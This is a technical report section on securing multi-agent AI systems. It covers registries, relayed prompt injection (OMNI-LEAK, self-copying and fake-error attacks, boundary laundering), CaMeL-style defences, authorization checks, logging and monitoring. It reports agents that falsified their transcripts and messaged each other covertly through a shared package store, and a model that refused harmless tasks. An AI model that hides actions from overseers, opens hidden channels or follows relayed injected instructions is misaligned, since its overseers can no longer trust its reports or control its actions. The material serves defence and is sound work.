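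The owner also writes a *contact policy*, which sets how many one-time keys each caller may receive. One rule might allow any purchasing agent in the company 10 keys, while another allows one employee's purchasing agent 15. The most specific matching rule applies, so the employee's agent may receive 15. An agent that matches no rule may not receive any.

The purchasing agent contacts the supplier-checking agent as follows:

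1. The purchasing agent asks the Provider for permission. The Provider checks the policy, sends the supplier-checking agent's details and a single one-time key, and reduces the number of keys remaining.
2. The purchasing agent checks the owner's signatures on the details and the key.
3. The agents connect with mutual TLS. The purchasing agent presents the one-time key and its own registration, signed by the Provider.
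4. The supplier-checking agent checks both and creates an *access control token* for the purchasing agent.
5. The purchasing agent attaches this token to each request until the token expires or reaches its request limit. It then needs another one-time key.

The token is tied to both agents through a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method by which two parties compute a shared secret from each other's public values. Let $a$ be the purchasing agent's long-term secret number and $b$ the secret half of the one-time key. Their public halves are $g^a$ and $g^b$, where $g$ is a public number and all calculations are modulo a large prime. Both agents can compute

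$$K = \text{KDF}\big((g^b)^a\big) = \text{KDF}\big((g^a)^b\big),$$

where KDF is a function that turns the shared secret into an encryption key. The Provider has only $g^a$ and $g^b$, from which it can't feasibly compute $K$. The supplier-checking agent then creates

$$\text{token} = \text{Enc}_K(N, T_{\text{issued}}, T_{\text{expire}}, Q_{\max}, g^a),$$

which encrypts a random number, the issue and expiry times, the maximum number of requests and the purchasing agent's public key. If another agent steals the token and presents it under its own identity, the supplier-checking agent will see that the public key doesn't match.

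The owner can use these limits to control how much damage a hijacked caller can do. With 15 one-time keys and 20 requests per token, the purchasing agent can send at most 300 requests before the owner has to allow more. Tighter limits reduce the potential damage further but require more frequent contact with the Provider.

### SAGA's security and cost

Syros and colleagues argue that SAGA is secure but give no mathematical proof. They assume that the Provider follows the protocol, that nobody has stolen a user's login, and that TLS and the other cryptography work as intended.

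SAGA's developers also tested it against eight attacks. SAGA stopped an agent that had no valid certificate, one that had no key or token, and one whose token had expired or run out of requests. It also stopped agents that copied another agent's registration, used another agent's token, contacted someone whose policy excluded them, or tried to register copies of themselves. The eighth attacker had a valid token, and SAGA accepted its requests until the token ran out. This attack is the most like a prompt injection, in which the purchasing agent keeps its identity and credentials but follows someone else's instructions.

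Blocking an agent by removing it from the contact policy may not end its existing access immediately, although Syros and colleagues say at one point that it does. Their protocol checks only the token's holder, expiry and request limit. The policy is stored at the Provider, which the agents don't consult again until they need a new key. To cut off the purchasing agent at once, the supplier-checking agent would also have to discard the token.

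The token doesn't specify a task or an operation either. It can limit the purchasing agent to 20 requests, but it can't permit questions about laptop sellers while forbidding questions about their bank details. A company that used SAGA would still need scopes or another way to authorize each request.

SAGA adds little delay. For $m$ requests, Syros and colleagues model the added time as

$$c(m) = (\text{RTT} + t_{\text{crypto}}) \times \left\lceil \frac{m}{Q_{\max}} \right\rceil,$$

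where RTT is the time for a message to reach the Provider and return, and $t_{\text{crypto}}$ is the time for the cryptography, which they measured at 7 milliseconds. If each visit to the Provider costs 165 milliseconds in total, 100 requests take an extra 16.5 seconds with one request per token, but only 1.65 seconds with ten.

They estimated the cost for three tasks, with one agent in Asia, the other in Europe, the Provider in the western United States, and ten requests per token.

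| Task | Time without SAGA | Time SAGA adds | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule a meeting | 50.8 seconds | 0.165 seconds | 0.3% |
| Compile an expense report from emails | 28.2 seconds | 0.165 seconds | 0.6% |
| Write a blog post | 364.9 seconds | 0.165 seconds | 0.05% |

The language models took up nearly all of the time, as in Prakash's tests of AIP. Syros and colleagues calculated the network delays from published measurements instead of running agents on three continents, so a real deployment could be slower. But the cryptography would have to take many times longer before anyone waiting for a laptop order noticed it.

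### If someone compromises the Provider

SAGA depends heavily on its Provider. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, two of whom had also worked on SAGA, carried out attacks from a compromised Provider in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026). Such a Provider can register a user without checking their identity, give an attacker extra one-time keys, or falsely confirm that it has deactivated an agent. In SAGA's prototype, the Provider also included the authority that issued certificates, so an intruder in the Provider could probably impersonate other agents too.

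Laws and colleagues tested three defences and measured how many of the most common requests each could handle compared with ordinary SAGA.

| Defence | How it works | Requests handled, compared with SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine-resilient copies | Several machines must agree on every decision | About 1% |
| Monitoring | A trusted program compares the Provider's messages with the changes in its database | About 95% |
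| Auditing | Users send test requests whose correct answers they already know | About 85% |

Byzantine-resilient copies give the strongest protection. To tolerate $f$ malicious machines, the system needs $3f+1$ machines in total, so tolerating one requires four. Constant communication between the machines makes this too slow for most agents, and Laws and colleagues suggest using it only for the most sensitive ones. None of this stops a compromised machine from leaking the personal data it stores.

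Auditing is cheaper, and a company can do it without the Provider's help. The auditor might register two agents that may not contact each other, then check that the Provider keeps them apart. If the auditor makes $m$ checks every $\delta$ seconds, the Provider misbehaves on a fraction $\alpha$ of requests, and each check detects misbehaviour with probability $q$, the mean time to detection is

$$\frac{\delta}{1-(1-\alpha q)^m}.$$

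If four checks run every 15 seconds and always catch an attack on the requests they test, a Provider that misbehaves on one request in ten would go undetected for 44 seconds on average. At one request in a hundred, the average rises to more than six minutes.

The formula assumes that the Provider treats the auditor like everyone else. An intruder who wants only the laptop company's supplier data could misbehave only towards that company's agents, and another customer's audits would never detect it. The laptop company would have to run checks with its own agents. Monitoring covers everyone's requests, but it requires trusted access to the Provider's messages and database.

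### Direct links, a broker or a shared store

SAGA combines a central registry with direct links between agents. A company can also send every message through a *broker*, a program that receives messages and passes them on, or let agents exchange files through shared storage.

With direct links, $n$ agents have

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

possible pairs. A hundred agents have 4,950, and adding one more agent creates another 100. Nobody could review that many pairs by hand, which is why SAGA's contact policies use patterns such as "any purchasing agent in the company".

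| | Direct links | Central broker | Shared store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections for 100 agents | Up to 4,950 | 100 | 100 |
| Where the company can block an exchange | At each agent | At the broker | In the store's read and write permissions |
| How the recipient learns who wrote a message | From the connection | From the broker | From the store's records or a signature |
| What stops if one part fails | That agent's or link's messages | All messages, if the broker fails | All exchanges, if the store fails |
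| What an intruder in the centre can read | Nothing, as there is no centre | Every message, unless the agents encrypt it for each other | Every file, unless the agents encrypt it for each other |

A broker is the easiest of these to control, because the company can apply its rules and keep its records in one place. It is also an attractive target for attackers. A company might reasonably use a broker for messages that can lead to a purchase and use direct links for routine questions.

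Shared storage is harder to control because it may not look like a channel. Suppose the company blocks all 4,950 direct links, but all hundred agents can read and write the same store of price lists. Any agent can leave a note that the other 99 can read, so the store creates 9,900 one-way paths. OpenAI's agents used a shared package store in this way in July 2026. SAGA would not prevent this, because agents don't need a one-time key from the Provider to write to a store they can already access.

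When the purchasing agent writes a file to a shared store, mutual TLS proves the agent's identity to the store. When the supplier-checking agent later opens the file, its connection proves only that it has reached the real store. The supplier-checking agent can't tell who wrote the file unless the store reliably records the author or the author signed it.

The simplest way to close these paths is to give each agent its own storage area. If all the agents need the same price list, one program can maintain it and give them read-only access. They then can't use the list to contact each other, although a mistake or malicious line in it will still reach all of them.

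A company can look for hidden paths between agents by drawing a map with an arrow from each agent to every store it can write to, and from each store to every agent that can read it. If the arrows lead from one agent to another, the first can send information to the second, perhaps through several stores and other agents. The map should include caches, package stores and any tool that can show one agent what another gave it.

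## Harmful instructions sent through legitimate channels

An attacker can also reach the purchasing agent through a channel the company approved. Suppose a supplier adds a line to its page in the supplier database saying buyers must send their negotiated price list to an outside address before ordering. The supplier-checking agent reads the page and repeats the requirement in its answer. The purchasing agent trusts the answer because it came from another of the company's agents, so it opens the price list and sends it.

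Every check succeeds, and the purchasing agent is allowed to read the price list and write to sellers. Authentication correctly identifies the supplier-checking agent as the sender of the answer, but it doesn't show that one sentence in the answer came from a supplier.

### The confused deputy problem

The supplier isn't allowed to read the price list, but the purchasing agent is, and the supplier got the list by influencing the agent. That makes the purchasing agent a *confused deputy*, like the credential proxy that an attacker tricks into sending out a seller's key. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) traces the term to a 1988 paper and applies it to multi-agent systems. In its account, the agent that reads the malicious text makes the attacker's request look like the trusted output of a trusted agent.

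An ordinary program can often avoid the problem by checking the permissions of whoever made the request, but here the supplier never makes a request that anyone could check. By the time the purchasing agent acts, the supplier's demand is just a sentence in another agent's answer. Narrower grants can only limit the damage.

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) showed how harmful instructions sent through legitimate channels defeat a database's access control. They built a system in which an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides up a job and gives the parts to other agents, could use a database agent and an email agent. The database had a public table of employees and a private table with their social security numbers. The attacker could not read the private table, and neither could the database agent when it worked for someone without permission.

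The attacker therefore put an instruction in the public table. When a user with full access asked an innocent question about an employee, the database agent read the instruction and retrieved the private numbers. It then passed them to the orchestrator with a request to email them to the attacker, and the email agent sent them.

Naik and colleagues ran this 3,000 times on each of five models, using ten attacks in two versions, five questions, three sizes of database and ten repetitions. They counted a success only if the right data reached the attacker's address. Every model except Claude Sonnet 4 was vulnerable to at least one attack. A model that failed only once in 3,000 runs would count as vulnerable, but the result still shows that database permissions alone can't prevent this kind of leak.

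### Four routes to the purchasing agent

Attackers can get a harmful message to the purchasing agent in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Route | What the attacker does | Do the channel's checks stop it? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relayed prompt injection | Puts an instruction in something a genuine agent reads | No | Keep outside text separate from instructions |
| Altered message | Changes a message between two genuine agents | Yes on the network, but not inside a proxy or broker that decrypts messages | Have the sending agent sign each message |
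| Impersonated agent | Steals an agent's credential, or sets up a lookalike agent | Not if the credential is valid or the company accepts unknown agents | Sender-constrained credentials and a list of trusted agents |
| Hostile operator | Runs a real agent under its own name | No, because the agent is who it claims to be | Give the agent no authority and treat its replies as untrusted |

If agents use API keys to post messages to a shared service, anyone who copies the supplier-checking agent's key can post a recommendation in its name without using prompt injection. Every agent that relies on the supplier-checking agent may then act on the recommendation, even though the thief has no access to those agents. Replacing the key stops the thief from posting more messages, but the company still has to find the false ones and any orders that resulted from them.

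A hostile operator might do harm without sending any instruction. Suppose the outside credit agent belongs to a company that also sells laptops. It could give competing laptop sellers undeserved poor credit ratings and sign each rating correctly, and none of its messages would look like an attack.

### Experiments from 2024 and 2025

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied instructions that tell each agent to copy them into its own output. The first agent in a chain read an email, a PDF or a web page that contained the attack, and the later agents summarised, edited or rewrote its work. The experiment used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 360 pairs of user requests and attacks. It also included attacks that didn't copy themselves, for comparison.

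When every agent could see the full message history, copying raised the success rate of scams, malware links and manipulated content by about 14% on GPT-4o and 209% on GPT-3.5. When agents saw only part of the history, the copying attack succeeded about 20% less often, but the ordinary attack struggled to get past two agents. However, in data thefts with more than three agents and a shared history, the ordinary attack did about 8% better, probably because the agents didn't also have to copy the instructions correctly.

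Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of 50 agents that talked in random pairs, and an attack that copied itself from agent to agent reached all of them in about 11 rounds. However, the attacker controlled one agent from the start, and the attack soon died out unless it also made the agents' memory system rate it as important.

Triedman and colleagues tested a different trick, in which the malicious text looks like an error message. A user asks the system to open a file or web page. The agent that opens it reads in a fake error message that the file must be run as a program before anyone can view it. The agent reports the error, and the orchestrator tells another agent to run the file in order to complete the user's request.

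The tests covered three frameworks for building agent systems (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with 2024 models from OpenAI and Google. Each combination of framework setup and model had 60 runs, covering three error messages and two ways of phrasing the user's request. Averaged over the models, a malicious web page got the system to run the attacker's program in 45% to 64% of runs. The per-model figures imply somewhat higher averages for AutoGen, between 67% and 77%. Ordinary prompt injections, based on three templates from earlier research, succeeded in 0% to 1% of runs.

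In that comparison, a fake error worked much better than those three templates, but this doesn't show that systems of agents are generally easier to attack than single agents. More worryingly, one agent's refusal didn't always protect the system. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program, but a file-reading agent then wrote its own version with a comment warning against using it, and a third agent ran it.

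*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested altered messages. A language model acting as the attacker intercepted everything sent to one agent and gave that agent new instructions, revising them as it saw more of the conversation. It couldn't change the other agents or their messages. The agents ran on GPT-4o in two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and answered science questions or wrote code.

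The attacks that He and colleagues tested succeeded between 40.7% and 99.3% of the time, depending on the task, the goal and how the agents were connected. Attempts to change the answers to biology questions in AutoGen succeeded 93.1% of the time with agents in a chain but only 40.7% with agents in a tree, probably because the last agent in a chain receives messages only from the agent before it, while agents in a tree can compare several answers. The researchers had no earlier attack to compare theirs with. They also gave the attacker the access that mutual TLS should deny, so the experiment measures the damage an attacker can do after taking over a proxy or broker, not how easily one can be taken over.

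### Results on newer models

Newer models resist prompt injection much better on some tests, but models differ widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition to attack single agents. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found much higher success rates, from 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.2% for GPT-5.2, on a set of tasks that included legal filings.

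A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can try again. Competitors got Claude Opus 4.5 to perform 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours at least once. In a small test of agents connected by A2A, *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) found that one prompt failed in all five runs, but succeeded in three of five when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate. A supplier can leave an instruction on its page for months, and the instruction has another chance to work each time a copy of the supplier-checking agent reads the page.

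*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of several agents together. It divided each set of tools in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, among two to four agents under an orchestrator. For example, an email agent, a calendar agent and a file agent replaced one office assistant. Each model faced 949 attacks in each of three setups: one with no added defence, one that protected each agent separately with a system called CaMeL, and one that used *multi-CaMeL*, which also protects the messages between agents.

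| Model | No added defence | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **12.9%** | **0.2%** | **0.0%** |

The two strongest models did very well without any added defences. But the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score of zero may reflect those particular attacks rather than general resistance. Fable 5 also refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looked like an attack, so its result may not carry over to ordinary work.

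### Marking, filtering and signing messages

The simplest defence is to mark text by its source. Lee and Tiwari's LLM Tagging adds a marker to everything an agent writes, so the next agent can tell it from the user's request. In the laptop order, the supplier-checking agent's answer would carry a note saying that another agent wrote it. Lee and Tiwari found that tagging and older defences worked well together, but that neither was enough alone. Tagging depends on the model giving marked text less weight, and a marker can't guarantee that it will.

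A company can also filter messages as they enter and leave each agent. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested this on six agents that analysed financial documents. The filter checks that a message has the expected format, uses a small model to look for instructions, and limits the message's length. It reduced the success rate of attacks through tool results from 43% to 9.5%. It added 12 milliseconds per message and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. The filter has to recognise an attack to stop it, so an attacker who can keep rewording a message may eventually get through.

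Paul and Nandy also report that signing messages and recording their history reduced attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. That is surprising, because a signature proves who sent a message, and a genuine agent that repeats a supplier's malicious line will sign it correctly. Some of the attacks in their study came from genuine agents that an attacker had already influenced. The history attached to each message may have helped, but the paper doesn't separate its effect from that of the signatures. Restricting each agent's tools stopped agents from using tools outside their roles but did not reduce attacks between agents.

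Paul and Nandy give an attack success rate of 4.2% with all the defences combined, but the figures in their results table average about 3.2%. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported only the worst result of the three for each attack. They didn't measure how the defences affected the agents' ordinary work. The results are reasonable evidence that filters help, but not a sound basis for predicting how many attacks a current system would stop.

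### Tracking where information came from

*Information-flow control* records where each piece of data came from and restricts what the system may do with it. The restrictions follow the data when a program copies it, combines it with other data or sends it elsewhere. Ordinary software can enforce these restrictions without relying on a language model to detect an attack.

CaMeL does this for one agent with two models. The *planning model* receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never what the tools return. It writes a short program that specifies which tools to use and in what order. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text, for example to find a price on a supplier's page, but it can't use tools. An interpreter then runs the program and tracks where every value came from.

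Let $S(x)$ be the set of sources behind a value $x$. If a program computes $y$ from $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, then

$$S(y) = S(x_1) \cup \cdots \cup S(x_n).$$

A summary of the employee's request and a supplier's page is therefore recorded as coming from both, even if the supplier's page contributed only one word. The interpreter can use this record to block an action. A company could forbid the purchasing agent from emailing anything derived from the price list to an address outside the company. That rule would have stopped the leak at the start of this section, even if the malicious line had fooled both agents.

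CaMeL prevents a supplier's page from adding steps to the plan of the agent that reads it. If the plan is to look up ten sellers and return their prices, the agent will do only that. The protection can fail when the agent's answer goes to another agent.

### Why protecting each agent separately isn't enough

Suppose the purchasing agent asks for a list of suitable sellers, then pastes the list into a second question asking the supplier-checking agent to confirm their delivery times. The purchasing agent's planning model never receives the list, because the interpreter inserts it while the program runs. But the supplier-checking agent treats the whole second question as its user's request, so its planning model interprets the malicious line in the list as an instruction and can add a harmful step to its plan.

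Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They demonstrated it with three agents on GPT-5.2, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the agents to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a malicious instruction to send a copy to an outside email address. The plans of the orchestrator and the database agent didn't change, but the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which then planned an extra email to the attacker.

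They also proved that in any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data change an agent's plan. The proof assumes that users can ask any agent to return a tool's result or to use it in a later call to a tool or another agent, and most useful agents can do both.

The proof doesn't show how often this happens. In the experiment, protecting each agent separately stopped all but about nine of 4,745 attempted attacks, and boundary laundering caused all of those successes. Running CaMeL in each agent also blocked the OMNI-LEAK attack in all five trials on GPT-5.2, because that attack has to change the database agent's own plan. A company that can't change how its agents communicate would still gain a lot from protecting each one.

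### Separating instructions from data

Multi-CaMeL closes the gap by dividing each message between agents into two parts. One part contains the instruction, and the other contains any data that came from tools. For the second question in the laptop order, it works like this:

1. The purchasing agent's planning model writes the instruction "confirm delivery times for the attached sellers".
2. The interpreter attaches the list of sellers as separate data, along with a record of its sources.
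3. The interpreter checks that the instruction doesn't depend on anything a tool returned. If it does, the interpreter blocks the message.
4. The supplier-checking agent's planning model reads only the instruction and writes a program that looks up each seller in the list.
5. The program opens the list when it runs. The malicious line is in the data, where it can't add a step to the plan.

Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack in the experiment. With 949 attacks per model, the true success rate on attacks like these could still be as high as 0.4%.

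The larger drawback is that the agents complete fewer ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a test in which an orchestrator and four other agents answer questions about industrial equipment. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The additional drop from multi-CaMeL was small enough to be due to chance for every model, so a company that already accepts CaMeL's lower success rate has little reason not to protect the messages too.

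Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Suppose a seller's page says that another company has taken over its laptop business. An ordinary agent could look up that company, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already included that step. Agents also sometimes accepted the wrong data. If the supplier-checking agent can't find the price of a 14-inch laptop and returns the 15-inch price instead, the purchasing agent's program may use that price without detecting the error.

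Developers also have to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model must write code to read that output. They only have to do this once per tool, but it might be a lot of work for a company with hundreds of tools.

### Letting text inform a decision without granting authority

A supplier's page can't extend a grant, but it should be able to affect which laptops the company buys, because the agent reads it for that purpose. Zhou and Zhang suggest specifying which decisions each source may influence. For example, the supplier's page could provide a price and a delivery date but not a new spending limit.

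Structured messages make this easier. The supplier-checking agent could return a seller's identification number, a price, the number of laptops in stock and a delivery date instead of a paragraph of advice. A program can reject any message that contains something else, and a date field can't hold a request to send the price list elsewhere. The restriction also excludes some useful information, such as a warning that a seller's laptops often arrive damaged. If the company adds a comments field for such warnings, it has to treat that field as untrusted.

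An answer can follow a strict format and still be untrustworthy. Zhou and Zhang give the example of asking a source whether a draft is approved for release outside the company. The source can only answer yes or no, but a false yes could expose confidential data. The system therefore has to check the source's authority to approve the release as well as the format of its answer.

Summaries make that authority harder to track. The supplier-checking agent might combine a manager's approval of one seller with another seller's claim to have been approved, and report both as acceptable. Zhou and Zhang propose linking each statement in a summary to the original evidence, including any limits on the approval. Doing so is still a research problem when an agent rewrites several sources at once.

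### What tracking can miss

Tracking can fail when its records are wrong. CaMeL's interpreter can miss an indirect influence, and multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. Suppose a program starts with the answer "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a supplier's page mentions a discount. If the page mentions no discount, the program never runs the line that changes the answer, so the interpreter may record "no" as trusted even though the answer depended on the page. Some other systems have a language model assign the labels. According to Zhou and Zhang, SafeFlow uses one to mark risks in messages and tool results, so its protection depends partly on that model's accuracy.

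Multi-CaMeL also assumes that each agent takes instructions from only one other agent. The supplier-checking agent breaks this assumption if it works for both the purchasing agent and the invoice agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest restarting it for each caller, because its history with one could contain untrusted text that affects its work for the other. They leave shared stores and agents that message each other freely to future research. In a shared store, no single message marks the point where one agent's data becomes another's instruction, so the store would have to keep a record of each file's sources with the file.

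Even perfect tracking can't detect a supplier's lie. Suppose the purchasing agent's plan is to order from the cheapest seller that has ten laptops in stock. A seller with no laptops can claim to have ten at a very low price, and the agent, following its plan, will order from that seller. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *branch steering*, because the false data determines which of the plan's existing steps the agent takes. To catch it, the company has to check the claim against another source or have someone review the order before it goes out.

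## Monitoring agents, approving their actions and cutting off access

A company can use an ordinary program to check each agent's order against company rules just before it goes out. The program can block an order that breaks the rules, even when a malicious supplier record has fooled every agent involved.

### Checking every request

The check has two parts. An *enforcement point* between the agent and the ordering system holds each request and queries a *decision point*, which applies the company's rules and returns yes or no. The enforcement point then forwards or refuses the request and records the result. This lets a company keep its rules in one place and put enforcement points in front of the database, the ordering system and the email server.

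These parts often come from different vendors, so the AuthZEN working group of the OpenID Foundation, which standardises login protocols, has defined a common format for the requests and responses they exchange. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) contains the final version. For the laptop order, the request might look like this:

| Part of the question | Example |
|---|---|
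| Subject | Copy 417 of the purchasing agent, acting for the employee |
| Action | Order ten laptops for 14,900 dollars |
| Resource | The company's account with the seller |
| Context (optional) | Friday at 10:02, job 5521 |

The decision point answers yes or no and can include a reason. If it answers no, it can also specify what would change the answer, such as a stronger login by the user. If an error occurs while it is evaluating one request in a batch, the answer to that request defaults to no.

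If the company wants a manager to approve an order before it goes through, the decision point should return a no with instructions for getting the approval. A yes with conditions is riskier, because the specification allows an enforcement point to reject a request when it can't interpret the conditions, but doesn't require it to.

AuthZEN leaves the policy language to each vendor. Each authorization request also has only one subject, so the company has to decide where to record the user and any earlier agents. A decision point can't apply a $15,000 limit if the enforcement point doesn't send it the price.

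### A test of per-request checks

Zhou and Zhang list several systems that check each tool call. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe one that they tested widely. Each Progent rule specifies a tool and the inputs it may receive. One rule might be "place an order if the quantity is ten and the total is at most 15,000 dollars". Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An attacker could fool that model too, so a program called a solver compares the old rules $P$ with the proposed rules $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ permits, Progent applies the change automatically only when

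$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Suppose the agent has chosen a seller. A new rule that limits orders to that seller takes effect at once, but a rule that permits emails to an unknown address needs approval.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On ASB, another test of prompt injection, Progent lowered the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many ordinary tasks as without it. These experiments used GPT-4o, and every expansion was approved automatically to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. In a system with a coordinator and six other agents, Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

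The benefit is smaller for models that already resist prompt injection. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, which a human reviewer might also miss. Progent doesn't address attacks that change only what an agent writes. If the supplier-checking agent recommends a dishonest seller, an order for ten laptops at $14,900 will still match the rules.

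### What to record, and where

A useful log entry lets an investigator reconstruct an action without asking the agent about it.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and job | Friday at 10:02:14, job 5521 |
| Agent instance | Purchasing agent, copy 417, version 12 of its instructions |
| User | The employee |
| Delegation chain | Employee, then purchasing agent |
| Operation | Order ten laptops from seller 88 for 14,900 dollars |
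| Decision | Allowed under version 31 of the ordering rules |
| Outcome | The seller confirmed the order at 10:02:16 |

The log needs separate fields for the decision and the outcome because a permitted order can still fail, or the seller's reply may never arrive. It should contain a fingerprint of the access token instead of the token itself, which a thief could copy.

The enforcement point and the ordering system should write these entries to a store that the agents can't change. An agent's own transcript can help explain why it acted, but it may be false. In the July 2026 incident, METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The falsification METR saw was all small in scale, but someone who read only the transcripts could have missed it. Records from the services the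 agents used would give investigators a second account to compare with the transcripts.

A company can also make tampering visible by linking the entries. If $e_i$ is the $i$th entry and $H$ is a hash function, the log stores

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i).$$

Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If the company regularly copies the latest fingerprint to a separate system, an intruder can't rewrite the older entries without leaving a mismatch. The method can't reveal an action that nobody logged.

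### Watching traffic between agents

Individual log entries may all look normal while the pattern across agents does not. The easiest pattern to check is which agents contact each other. *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring* (2026) uses a *traffic matrix*, a grid with a row for each sender and a column for each recipient. If the agents may communicate only with an orchestrator, every cell outside the orchestrator's row and column should be zero. A message sent directly from the supplier-checking agent to an invoice agent would stand out. Anomalies are harder to spot when agents may contact anyone, because few cells should be zero.

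A monitor can also count messages and measure their size. A purchasing agent that normally sends 20 messages an hour and suddenly sends 2,000 deserves attention. But in the Help Net Security interview, Vinay Thakker describes a hijacked support agent that leaks a few customer records at a time inside its ordinary replies, so its message volume might never look unusual.

Writes to shared stores need their own monitor because they may not appear as messages. OpenAI's agents, for example, sent messages by creating directories in the package store. A monitor that compared new directory names with the names of real packages might have caught this. Such a monitor would raise few false alarms in a store where only one program has a reason to write.

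The most thorough method is to read what the agents send, but even a fairly accurate content filter can overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms. Suppose a company's agents send 10,000 messages a day, 20 of them are malicious, and the filter catches 18 of those. At the 2.3% false-alarm rate that Paul and Nandy measured, it will also flag about 230 harmless messages, so only about 7% of its alerts will be real. Agents can also use abbreviations or codes that the filter doesn't recognise.

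| What to watch | Privacy cost | Running cost | Main source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contacts whom | Moderate | Low | New helpers and changed workflows |
| Volume | Moderate | Low | Busy periods and retries |
| Writes to shared stores | Low to moderate | Low, once someone has listed the expected writers | Software updates |
| Content | High | High, especially if a language model reads every message | Harmless text that resembles an instruction |

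The first two methods are less private than they seem. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) argues that contacts, timing and volume can reveal work an organisation hasn't finished. If the company's agents contact three laptop sellers and then a credit agent, an observer could guess that it is about to buy laptops. Some outside companies can already see part of this traffic. The paper reports that Cloudflare, Amazon and Google handled the incoming connections for 75% of the 1,424 remote endpoints it found in the public MCP registry.

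It makes sense to monitor contacts, volume and writes everywhere, and to read content mainly where a message could lead to a payment or a disclosure. The records also need to be combined. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of three teams of 15 agents, each team with its own monitoring. If every agent sent two prices to the same outside address, each team would see only 30 of the 90 prices sent.

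Researchers have built detectors that look for such patterns. One, which *SAIGuard* (2026) uses for comparison, flags agents whose messages differ from those of the agents around them. Such a detector could flag a specialist with an unusual job, and it might miss a group of agents that misbehave together.

Someone also has to decide what to do about an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that responders traced it to agents using a message board. On-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. A company should choose in advance which alerts will automatically pause its agents, so that a tired employee doesn't have to decide at night.

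### Asking a person to approve

Some decisions need a person, such as whether to accept a best quote of 15,400 dollars that exceeds the employee's grant. That person may no longer be at the computer, so Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID protocol, sends the request to their own device.

1. The purchasing agent's program contacts the authorization server, identifies the employee and includes a short message about the order.
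2. The server checks the program's identity and sends a request to the employee's phone.
3. The employee confirms their identity, perhaps with a fingerprint, and approves or refuses.
4. If the employee approves, the server gives the program a token. The program can keep asking for the result or wait for the server to send a notification.

The agent never handles the employee's password, and the employee doesn't need an open browser. However, the program supplies the message shown on the phone. If a hijacked agent can influence that text, it could ask for approval to order ten laptops and then order something else.

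The approval should therefore apply to one exact order. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) at ChainIT, which sells identity and payment technology, propose a design for this. Their system computes a fingerprint of the payer, recipient, amount, payment method and other details, and the person approves that fingerprint. If any important detail changes, the fingerprint no longer matches and the payment fails. The person still has to see an accurate description of the order, so a trusted program should produce that description from the same details.

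Otsuka and colleagues object that CIBA can't keep up with autonomous agents because nobody can answer thousands of requests a day. The protocol may still suit an occasional large purchase.

### Evidence on approval fatigue

Frequent approval requests may also get people into the habit of clicking yes. NIST compares this with an attack in which someone who has stolen a password sends login requests to the owner's phone until the owner accepts one. An agent that asks too often could have the same effect without any attacker. NIST also warns that agents can request passwords through MCP's feature for asking users questions, contrary to the protocol's specific advice.

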